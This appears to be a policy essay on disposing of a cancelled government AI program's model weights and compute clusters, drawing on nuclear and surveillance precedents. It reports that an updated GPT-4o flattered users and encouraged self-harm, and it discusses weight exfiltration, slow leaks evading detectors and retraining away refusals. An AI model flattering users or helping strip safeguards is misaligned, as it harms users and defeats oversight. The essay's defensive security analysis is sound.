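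A later government might also misuse the model, and it could change any strict rules that today's ministers write for the vault. Such a government could train a new model anyway, but that would take months and need a large data centre that other countries may be watching, while officials could open the vault in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing.

The ease of restarting matters most to a rival. Judged by how quickly it could restart, a program that keeps its weights under its own control has done little more than pause. Supporters of storage can point out that deleting the weights leaves the knowledge of how to build the model untouched. RAND, an American research institute, notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people, which makes it much harder to contain than weights. Supporters of deletion reply that if a government can gather the weights in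 one place, it also has the best chance of destroying them.

Whether to keep the weights should usually depend on why the program was cancelled. A government that only wants to save money can keep them, but if the model is dangerous, the sensible default is to delete them, perhaps after a short period of study. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed, as a compromise, keeping the model offline for researchers and setting a date for permanent deletion.

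Governments find it easy to postpone destruction dates. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the known stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 the organization's member states recommended destroying them in June 1999. They then postponed this so that scientists could work on vaccines and drugs, and kept postponing it for decades. In 2014 staff at a government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room. A law on stored weights could require the custodians to delete the file on a set date unless parliament votes to keep it.

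### How to store the file

Once a government decides to keep the weights, its staff could proceed in this order:

1. They calculate the fingerprint of the original file in front of witnesses.
2. They encrypt the file on a computer with no network connection, along with the code and instructions for running the model.
3. They decrypt one copy as a test and compare its fingerprint with the original.
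4. They write the encrypted file to several drives or tapes and lock these in at least two guarded buildings.
5. They divide the key among its holders and erase every unencrypted copy they can find.

The witnesses are important because encrypted data looks random. A later inspector can confirm that the file has not changed since the ceremony, but has to rely on the witnesses to know what it contains.

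An access log should record everyone who enters the vault or touches a drive. Staff can make the log hard to falsify by including in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous one. If somebody alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match, and key holders who keep the latest hash elsewhere can detect the change. Some visits may never be logged, so the vault also needs cameras, tamper-evident seals and a rule that nobody enters alone.

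Drives fail, and flash memory can lose data if it sits for years without power. Once a year, staff should read each copy and compare its fingerprint with the record, which they can do without the key. If a copy has changed, they should replace it with a duplicate of one that still matches. They also need to move the file to new drives every few years and destroy the old ones. Someone could take a copy during a move, but they couldn't use it without the key unless they broke the encryption.

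Nobody can guarantee that encryption will protect the weights for decades. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the National Security Agency has warned that foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A thief could do the same with encrypted weights, so the encrypted copies need guarding too.

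### Splitting the key

If only one official holds the key, that person can open the file alone and might lose the key. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, solves both problems. Staff divide the key into shares and choose how many holders must combine theirs to recover it.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and uses them to draw a curve:

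*y* = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

Each holder receives one point on the curve.

| Holder | *x* | Share (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| The program's agency | 1 | 50 |
| The national archive | 2 | 64 |
| The supreme court | 3 | 84 |
| Parliament | 4 | 110 |
| A university | 5 | 142 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is its height where *x* is zero. The first three holders can calculate it as 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Any other three get the same answer with different multipliers. The agency and the archive together can work out only that the key equals the court's share minus 42. Since they do not know the court's share, the key could still be anything. Real systems use keys of up to 78 digits and a form of arithmetic based on remainders, which ensures that two holders learn nothing about the key.

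Suppose any three of five shares can reconstruct the key, and each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share over 20 years. The chance that fewer than three shares survive is 0.9%, compared with a 10% chance of loss if a single keeper held the whole key. If each holder also has a 10% chance of giving its share to a thief, the chance that the thief gets at least three is also 0.9%. These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Five offices of one ministry would not, because a single minister could give orders to all of them.

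Three holders can also destroy the key by destroying their shares, since the two remaining shares are not enough to recover it. In general, if *k* of *n* holders are needed to open the file, any *n* − *k* + 1 can make it permanently unreadable. A four-of-five rule makes the file harder to open but lets any two holders make the weights unreadable, a trade-off that may be worth making for a dangerous model.

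Over several decades, a thief might collect the shares one at a time. The holders can prevent this by periodically replacing all five shares with points on a new random curve that gives the same key. Old shares do not work with new ones, so a thief with two old shares has to start again. However, three holders who secretly kept their old shares could still recover the key.

Opening the file is the riskiest step because any person or computer with access to the complete key can copy it. The holders should combine their shares of the key inside a sealed device that decrypts the weights without revealing the key. This protects the key, but the weights themselves are exposed once they are decrypted.

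The same mathematics can protect the file without encryption. Staff can split the weights directly, giving each of the five holders a one-terabyte share. No future advance in mathematics or computing would let two holders reconstruct any of the model. This method requires five terabytes of storage and makes checks slower, but these are small drawbacks for a file that has to stay secret for 30 years.

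### Why stored weights are easier to guard

A model in use has to be readable because chips need the data unencrypted while they calculate, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. The draft calls for future chips to resist physical tampering, which current commercial security features are not designed to prevent. A service with hundreds of running copies also needs engineers, software updates and network connections, each of which gives an attacker another way in, while a drive in a locked container needs none of them.

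Switching a model off also stops outsiders from collecting its answers to train models of their own. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this to American models, extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests.

Operators can slow the theft of weights from a running model by limiting how much data leaves the building. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever method the thief used. The time needed is

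days to steal the file = size of the file ÷ data allowed out per day

A thief who copies out one gigabyte a day needs 1,000 days to steal a one-terabyte file. If the guards have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the chance that they miss it for all 1,000 days is about 1 in 23,000.

The limit has to allow for compression. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about sixteenfold with little loss of quality. If a one-terabyte model could be compressed as much, stealing it would take about 62 days, and the thief would have a better than even chance of going undetected. To make the theft take 1,000 days again, the operator would have to reduce the limit to about 62 megabytes a day.

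Such limits suit a research site better than a public service. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. One gigabyte a day would serve about 33,000 people. A service with a million users would need 30 gigabytes a day, enough to copy out the whole uncompressed file in 33 days.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if an attacker takes over the software. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Operators can also check whether a model's answers contain hidden data, but *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that very slow leaks can escape such checks. These leaks would take far too long to carry a whole model but could carry a small secret, such as an encryption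 key.

The operator can set the network transfer limit for stored weights to zero. The remaining danger is that someone carries a drive out of the facility, and guards have long experience preventing the theft of valuable objects.

### How well laboratories protect weights now

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in a report for RAND. They also identified 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by one co-author's security firm, Irregular.

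| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a level 5 attack as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. No laboratory is known to be ready for such an attack. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

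Eighteen months later, the estimates were only slightly higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with security reviews told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal adds that the company's own risk report in August had listed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with previously unknown software flaws, as threats its safeguards could not handle. The company said that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

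*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at about level 3. It describes a reported breach in April 2026, when a contractor's access let unauthorised people use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but the case shows how a trusted outside firm can weaken a laboratory's controls.

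The draft standard is meant to enable laboratories to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A vault for stored weights could probably reach it sooner, since it needs no new chips and very few staff. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those for American rooms that hold secret intelligence, with no windows, shielding against radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the material is in locked containers.

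If a program ran at level 3 for two years before its cancellation, a foreign intelligence service may already have the weights. Guarding or deleting the official copy would still keep the model from criminals and later thieves.

### Who could hold the weights for decades

The agency that ran the program knows the model best and can vet staff through the state's security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. But the agency is also the most likely to want the program back, and people guarding something they value may hold on to it, as CIA officials did with the shellfish toxin. Secret agencies can also fail at security. In 2016 a CIA programmer copied the agency's hacking tools, and the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published them the following year.

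A national archive is used to keeping records for longer than any government lasts, and its staff have no interest in restarting the program. However, archivists mainly preserve records so that people can eventually see them. Few archives could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights, and an archive that moved its drives into a military vault would depend on the military again.

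Courts are more independent of ministers and already keep evidence under seal. A judge could decide whether a request to open the file meets the conditions in the law. But courts usually keep evidence for a particular case, and few have the buildings or technical staff to maintain drives for 30 years.

Different institutions can hold the key and the file, so no single one has to do everything. The agency could guard the encrypted drives, the archive could do the yearly checks, and both could hold key shares alongside the court and parliament. This works as long as these bodies stay independent. A government that takes control of the courts and parliament could collect enough shares within a week, so at least three of the five holders should be outside its control, perhaps in other countries.

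A joint body with a rival country would divide control the furthest. Each country could hold half of the information needed to reconstruct the decryption key and split its half among five people, any three of whom could recover it. Decrypting the weights would then take three people from each country. If relations broke down, either country could make the weights unreadable by destroying its half, and a country that seized the vault would have only encrypted drives. The weights would no longer serve as insurance, because neither country could use them against the other, but they would remain available for research or a joint inquiry.

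Regular inspections, like those of the uranium that South Africa kept, would not be enough for weights, because a copy can be in use elsewhere while the file is in the vault. The rival would need its half of the key from the day the weights were sealed, and even then it would control only the copies that the program had declared.

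## Transferring the weights to another owner

A government that wants neither to delete its weights nor to guard them for decades can give them to someone else. Shipping a physical asset, such as Russia's diluted uranium, removes it from the original owner's possession, but sending weights only copies them. Each transfer therefore adds a holder, unless the government then finds and deletes every copy of its own.

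Each additional holder of the weights raises the chance of theft. If each holder has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in any year, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft over 30 years is 26% with one holder, 45% with two and 78% with five.

If the program has always encrypted its weights and kept the keys in devices that do not release them, it can hand over those devices to the new owner. This is the closest a file can come to being transferred like a physical object, but it does not remove any copies that someone decrypted earlier.

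### What the new owner needs besides the file

The weights are useless without the code that specifies how they fit together and how the model turns text into numbers. Public software can run common designs, but an unusual one needs the cancelled program's code. The new owner also needs chips, about 16 H100s for a trillion-parameter model, and engineers who can keep the service running. To continue training the model, the owner would also want the larger checkpoint files and the records of earlier experiments.

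The program should also hand over its safety work: the filters that screen questions and answers, the test results and a list of known faults. A recipient can run the model without them, so they are easy to leave out.

How much of the cancellation's purpose survives depends on who receives the weights.

| Recipient | If the aim was to save money | If the model is dangerous | If a rival has to be convinced |
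|---|---|---|---|
| Another agency of the same state | The cost moves to another budget | The danger remains, under new management | The program appears to have changed its name |
| A laboratory that took part | A sale recovers some of the cost | The company has a commercial reason to use the model | The state can still call on the company |
| An ally or an international body | Others share the cost | Safety depends on the recipient's security | An ally can send the file back, but a joint body may reassure the rival |
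| The public | The public gets something for its money | Anyone can use the model, permanently | The rival has the model too |

### Total Information Awareness

A cancelled US program has moved to another agency before. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness (TIA) in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. John Poindexter, the retired admiral who ran the office in charge, wanted software that could search travel bookings, card payments, visa applications and other records for the patterns that precede a terrorist attack. The Congressional Research Service (2003) put the funding for TIA programs at $137.5 million that year. Critics feared a system for watching every American, and Poindexter's role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s added to their distrust.

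In September 2003 Congress cut off the money and ordered the office to close. The ban, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covers "any successor program" and the individual components that DARPA had developed. The same section exempts a set of tools for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which are described only in a classified annex. It also omits a rule from an earlier House version, reproduced in beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*, that would have barred agencies, with some exceptions, from transferring the program or its components to each other.

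Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, said, "The lights are out." Within months, officials told the Associated Press that some of the projects had moved to intelligence offices. The AP story, published by CBS News as *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, also reports that Congress left alone a similar $64 million program that used some of the same researchers.

In 2006 the reporter Shane Harris obtained documents showing where two of the main parts of Total Information Awareness (TIA) had gone. Harris explains in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had taken over TIA's core system and renamed it Basketball. A related set of analysis tools became Topsail. The same contractors continued the work. One contractor's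 employee warned colleagues by email that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion", according to Salon's *The names have been changed to protect the guilty* (2006). When Wyden asked three intelligence chiefs at a Senate hearing whether the projects had moved, two said they did not know. The third, a former NSA director, offered to answer in closed session.

Most later accounts rely on Harris's documents, but the Associated Press had reached the same general conclusion from its own sources two years earlier. Harris could not establish whether the NSA had used the tools on Americans, which the law did not allow. Congress itself had written the exception to the ban in a document the public could not read, and there is no evidence that anyone broke it.

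TIA had also been funding its main safeguard, a "privacy appliance" that would sit between analysts and the data, hide ordinary citizens' identities and keep a permanent record of every search. That work stopped when the funding ended, although the surveillance tools survived the cancellation. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concludes that the ban drove the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and blocked funding for privacy research.

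The same could easily happen to a cancelled AI program. An intelligence agency could take the weights without keeping the safety testers or the public reporting. Banning successor programs did not prevent such a transfer in 2003. A better cancellation order would forbid all transfers except to recipients it publicly names.

### Laboratories, allies and international bodies

The private laboratories that took part in a program can use its model more easily than anyone else because they have the chips and staff, and they may already hold copies. If the government only wants its money back, they are the natural buyers. But selling to one company gives it an advantage over its competitors at public expense. If South Korea ended its national program and shared a model among all five original teams, it would avoid that unfairness, and five teams would then hold the weights.

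Selling the weights to a domestic company would not convince a rival government that the program had ended, because the state could hire the company to resume the work, just as the NSA's research office kept the contractors from Total Information Awareness. The leading companies' security is also too weak to protect a dangerous model, since it would probably not stop the most capable foreign intelligence services from stealing the weights.

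Giving the weights to an ally adds little to the restart time, because the ally can return a one-terabyte file in under 15 minutes. Until then, the model can also leak through the ally's staff, contractors and backups.

An international body could be a more reassuring owner if the rival were a member and could monitor it. The body would need a guarded building, engineers and a rule on who may authorise use, and member states would probably argue over all three. A less ambitious option is inspection without ownership, as with South Africa's uranium, which the IAEA inspects but has never owned. A body that only inspected the weights would avoid most of the cost, but it could not tell whether a second copy existed.

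### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Unlike the American Congress, Japan gave a program's results to everyone. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that reasoned with logic, using many processors at once. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, led the work. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

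Japan's government let the Fifth Generation project end after 11 years rather than cancelling it early. By then the computer industry had gone in another direction. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* story, which reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it, "even foreigners". ICOT owned the copyright and removed all restrictions on use. It put 77 programs online that August.

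Hardly anyone could run the programs. They were written in a language called KL1, and the major ones needed the project's own machines, which had up to about 1,000 processors. A simpler version of KL1 for ordinary computers already existed, but ICOT (1993) admitted that it could not handle the large programs.

Foreign experts had foreseen the problem. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Michard (1992) advised the ministry to move the software to standard processors, document it in English and guarantee a support team for perhaps ten years, but the ministry paid for only a two-year extension. According to *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994), the extension cost ¥1.3 billion a year and had 40 researchers at ICOT, down from 90, and 50 people from outside companies, down from 500. Its total cost was about a twentieth of the original project's.

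The smaller team wrote a program that translated KL1 into C, a language nearly every computer could use, and released the first version in November 1993. By the end of 1994, people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files. The methods for programming the parallel machines were, Uchida writes, "mostly existing in the brains of the researchers", so ICOT set up joint projects with universities to pass them on. Universities also took the machines.

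ICOT closed in March 1995, and a successor body, AITEC, took over the software. AITEC's *ICOT Free Software* now presents the collection mainly as a record of what the researchers had tried, because some of the programs no longer run. Uchida, who worked at ICOT, had an interest in calling the extension a success. It did put the software into dozens of university courses, but the program itself did not survive. Giving everything away kept the results available but did not preserve the capability, because using the results took rare machines and people who understood them.

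Model weights would spread much more easily. They run on chips that anyone can rent, using software that thousands of engineers already know. A government that releases its weights today cannot count on the obscurity that limited the use of ICOT's programs.

### Why nobody can recall an open release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it released the weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Taking down the official page would leave those copies in use.

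The developer also loses control over how people use the model. It cannot check users' identities or watch for misuse. Users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model. They can also train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but that people determined to cause harm are a concern.

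### Removing dangerous abilities first

One compromise is to remove the model's dangerous abilities and release the rest. Developers can try to do this before training, by filtering the data, or afterwards, by altering the weights, which researchers call unlearning. A cancelled program with a finished model can only use unlearning. Filtering would mean training a new model, which could take months on the cluster the government is trying to close.

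Unlearning does not yet work well enough. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for a method that would remove an ability, leave related skills intact and withstand later tampering. They used harmless topics, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge in models of up to eight billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

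In one experiment, the altered models refused to answer any of 159 geography questions. When given lists of possible answers that included the right one, they picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This is weaker evidence that they kept the knowledge than it looks, because across all 159 questions they did no better than the small model that had supplied the lists. The Perl results are more worrying. The most careful edits removed about half of the model's ability to write working Perl without much harm to two other languages, but in all five trials a very small amount of further training restored at least half of the lost ability. Broader edits usually failed to remove the skill cleanly.

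These were small models, and better methods may appear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that even better unlearning would not stop users from giving a capable model the missing knowledge in their instructions.

Filtering has a better record, at least in biology. Casper and colleagues cite a method that greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous topics using less than 1% of the training compute. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that filtering makes a model resist later retraining, because a model that lacks information at release can still learn it quickly.

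Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Before releasing a model, a government should therefore test it with its safeguards removed, and keep the weights private if that version would be too dangerous to release.

### The case for open release

Taxpayers paid for the model, and an open release lets all of them use it and prevents one company or agency from controlling it. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, and may find faults that the model's developer missed.

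The size of the benefit is uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, but acknowledges that few studies have examined open AI models. It favours releasing each model only as far as its developer can show that doing so is safe.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that a 2024 American government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that officials build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. That finding concerned much weaker models than today's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem, because customers can also strip the safeguards from closed models if the company lets them do further training. This is true, but a company can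 stop offering that training, while a government can't take back a file it has handed over.

If the weights are released to everyone, neither of two rival governments gains by hiding a copy, and inspectors need not look for one. But criminals get the model too. This does little harm if the model is no better than those already free to download, as is the case for most of today's national models, but the harm could be enormous if the model is dangerous and nobody else can match it.

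### Existing models under the MIRI proposal

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using current AI that is safe, but ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training equivalent models from scratch in the same way. Inspectors at large data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

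Inspectors could fail to detect a model released before the treaty took effect. The 16 H100-equivalents that the proposal allows outside monitored sites are enough to run a trillion-parameter model. At 40% utilisation, they would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations, and restoring an ability that a developer had tried to remove would probably take far fewer operations. Limits designed to stop new frontier models would therefore do little to prevent changes to released ones. Governments negotiating such a treaty would need to agree on what happens to their unreleased models before it takes effect, because one of them could otherwise publish its best model just before then.

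### Giving away part of the program

A government can share much of a model's value without handing over the weights, for example by keeping the model on guarded servers and letting approved people send it questions. The operator can check users' identities, record what they ask and cut off anyone who misuses it. It can also widen access in stages and stop if something goes wrong, which Casper and colleagues recommend before any open release.

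A controlled service requires somebody to keep running the model. A running model is harder to guard than a stored file, and the program could return to full operation within hours. Users can also save the model's answers and train their own models on them. A controlled service therefore suits a program that ended for lack of money, or a fixed period of safety research before deletion.

The government could instead release a smaller or narrower model, such as one that forecasts the weather or translates a minority language. The safest approach is for developers to train this model separately, on data chosen for that job, so that it never learns the dangerous skills. If they train it on the large model's answers, they have to check what it learns from them. Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules that a developer can leave out of a release. The *Frontier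 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that this has worked only at small scale. The modules also have to be part of the design from the start, so this method cannot help a program that has already finished training.

Transferring only the research findings carries the least risk. The program could publish its scientific discoveries and the results of its safety tests, including the failures, while withholding the weights. It would have to be more careful with training methods, because publishing an efficient new technique would shorten the restart time for every country, including the program's own. Outside scientists could check a new material or a mathematical proof themselves, but they would have to take the safety results on trust without access to the model.

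## Dismantling, storing or reusing the compute clusters

The cluster that produced the weights can train a replacement in about five months, whatever a government does with the originals, so a rival will watch the cluster closely. The closest precedent is nuclear sites, where governments had to decide what to do with large, expensive plants after the programs that needed them ended.

### How governments close nuclear sites

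The IAEA's guidance describes three strategies for decommissioning nuclear plants. In immediate dismantling, workers start taking the plant apart soon after it shuts down. In deferred dismantling, also called safe enclosure, the operator removes the fuel, seals the rest of the plant and waits, often for decades, before dismantling it. The European Nuclear Society describes entombment, the third strategy, as encasing the remaining radioactive material in a long-lived structure, such as concrete, and leaving it on the site. The IAEA prefers immediate dismantling and treats entombment as a last resort, for example after a severe accident.

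Waiting to dismantle makes sense for some reactors. Much of the radiation inside an old reactor comes from cobalt-60 in the steel, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so after 50 years only about one part in 700 is left. A plant that handled plutonium gains almost nothing from a delay because plutonium decays slowly. A drawback of waiting is that the people who know where the pipes run retire.

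| Site | What it made for weapons | End of production | Site work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierrelatte, France | Highly enriched uranium | 1996 | Enrichment equipment removed by about 2010 | About €6 billion for both French sites |
| Marcoule, France | Plutonium | 1992 | Continues until at least 2040 | Included above |
| Rocky Flats, United States | Plutonium pits | 1989 | 1995 to 2005, then monitoring | About $10 billion |

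President Jacques Chirac announced in February 1996 that France would stop producing fissile material for weapons and close the plants. At Pierrelatte, workers removed the machinery of four enrichment units and left the buildings standing inside a larger nuclear complex. Dismantling Marcoule is taking much longer. Its reprocessing plant dissolved used fuel in acid to extract plutonium, and parts of it are too radioactive for people to enter. The cores of its old reactors contain thousands of tonnes of graphite, which must stay in place because France has no disposal site for it. A dedicated defence fund pays for the work, according to the government's 2016 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 52608*.

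France invited foreign diplomats, independent experts and journalists to see the two sites in 2008 and 2009. They could see that the plants were out of action, but they were not inspectors and took no measurements. France also kept its civilian enrichment and reprocessing industries, so closing the military plants lengthened its restart time less than the cost might suggest.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium pits for about 40 years. In early 1995 the US Department of Energy expected the cleanup to take about 65 years and cost over $37 billion, according to *Rocky Flats Accelerated Closure Concept* (2023). The contractor finished in October 2005. *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, puts the total cost at about $10 billion in 2005 prices.

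The work went quickly partly because the contractor stood to earn up to $560 million in extra fees for finishing early and under budget, and it shared this incentive with its workers. Workers found, for example, that they could wipe contaminated steel boxes with a chemical solution and ship them whole instead of putting on protective suits to cut them up. The site had about 1,475 of these boxes, some as big as a room, and 802 buildings and other structures.

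Congress also helped by deciding in 2001 that the site would become a wildlife refuge. A refuge worker spends far less time there than a resident would, so the cleanup did not have to meet the standard for housing. The department and its regulators agreed to act on any surface soil with more than 50 picocuries of plutonium per gram (a picocurie is a tiny unit of radioactivity). Between three and six feet down, the threshold was 3,000 picocuries per gram.

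Rocky Flats sent its nuclear material and waste to other sites, including the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government is still deciding what to do with surplus plutonium. Closing Rocky Flats therefore depended on another site staying open.

The checks on the cleanup had gaps. GAO found the contractor's procedures for measuring contamination sound, but the department had not independently assessed the quality of the results, even though its agreement with the regulators required it to. The department also did not complete an independent review of the contractor's radiation scans, and had no record of why it had decided not to. These gaps don't mean the site is unsafe, but a foreign government would want more evidence that it is safe.

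The refuge covers more than 4,500 acres. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Site, Colorado, Marks Historical Milestone* (2026), about 1,300 acres in the middle, where the factory stood, still have some contamination, and the department monitors them. The department anchored an old landfill with 267 concrete blocks in 2020 and installed a new system to remove uranium from groundwater in 2025. When the cleanup ended, it expected to spend $303 million looking after the site through 2080, more than 90 years after the last pit left the factory.

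Site work continues long after a weapons program ends because a government can stop production with one order, but the contamination has to be removed and stored somewhere else. Closing Rocky Flats also made production slower to restart, because the United States lost its only large pit factory. To help restart production, it is now converting the unfinished mixed-oxide fuel factory at Savannah River, left over from a failed disposal program, into a new pit factory.

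### Four options for a cluster

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips fills about 12,500 servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts. The chips alone cost $2.5 billion and draw 70 megawatts at full load. The rest of the server hardware raises the power draw to about 125 megawatts, before cooling.

| Option | Main cost | Time to restart the program | How inspectors check it |
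|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the chips | The value of the chips | One to two years, or less if the country can rent others | They match serial numbers and watch the destruction |
| Switch them off under watch | Guards, rent and lost use | Days or weeks to restart the cluster, then about five months of training | Seals, cameras and power meters |
| Convert them to permitted work | Monitoring and slower connections | Weeks to restore the connections, then about five months | They check what the chips are doing, continuously |
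| Sell them | Loss of control | Weeks if the state can take them back, one to two years if they go abroad | They have to follow every later sale |

These options resemble the nuclear strategies only loosely. A switched-off cluster is like a nuclear plant in safe enclosure, but waiting doesn't make chips easier to destroy the way it makes a reactor easier to dismantle. Conversion and sale have hardly any nuclear equivalent, because there is little demand for former plutonium factories.

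### Destroying the chips

Destruction begins with a list of every chip and its serial number. Technicians remove the chips in front of inspectors, who check each number against the list and follow the containers to the destruction site. The important part of an H100 is a piece of silicon slightly larger than a postage stamp, with stacks of memory beside it. Nobody can repair the silicon once it has cracked, so cracking it meets the standard that the IAEA's team applied in South Africa, which counted a part as destroyed if repairing it would cost more than making a new one.

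If workers shred whole servers, at about 130 kilograms each, they will have roughly 1,600 tonnes to process. A machine that shreds two tonnes an hour, running 16 hours a day, would finish in about seven weeks. The work is cheap compared with the chips. Inspectors can also monitor it more easily than warhead dismantlement, because the H100 is a commercial product and they can handle one without learning a state secret. To protect the model, workers also have to wipe or destroy the storage drives.

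A government might try to destroy fakes or faulty chips and keep the good ones. To detect this, inspectors can run a short calculation on a random sample of the chips before they are shredded. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are fakes and the inspectors test 500, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 16 are fakes, the chance is about 8%. The check would catch a government saving chips for a new cluster, but probably not one saving just enough to run a single hidden copy of the model.

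The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. Governments could not destroy chips unobserved, and they would need permission to salvage or resell any parts.

This rule matters because chips in large clusters regularly develop faults. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 9,000 a year. Technicians can fix many such faults on the spot, but a government that could write off chips without verification could soon build a second cluster from written-off chips that still worked.

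### Switching the cluster off under watch

Under the same proposal, chips must be off whenever inspectors cannot adequately determine what the chips are doing, and inspectors or approved instruments must continuously confirm that they stay off. The operator would shut down the servers and disconnect the power feeds. Inspectors would then seal the switches and doors, install cameras and leave a meter on the incoming power line.

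A shut-down hall is much easier to monitor than a working one. A hidden copy of the model needs 20 kilowatts, which is only 0.016% of the full cluster's load but would stand out in a building that should be using power only for lights and ventilation.

Switching off the cluster avoids an electricity bill of about $77 million a year, at $70 per megawatt-hour. The owner still has to pay for guards and rent, and keep out damp and dust. The larger loss is the work the chips could have done while their value was falling.

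A government can undo this kind of freeze quickly, as North Korea did. In 1994 it agreed to shut down its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors monitored the site with seals and cameras for eight years. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, and about two months later the reactor was running again. Because of the seals and cameras, everybody knew what was happening, but other governments did not stop it.

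In 2008, during another round of negotiations, North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of television cameras. It restarted the reactor in 2013 with a different cooling system that used river water. Destroying the most visible part of a plant can attract publicity without adding much to the time needed to restart it.

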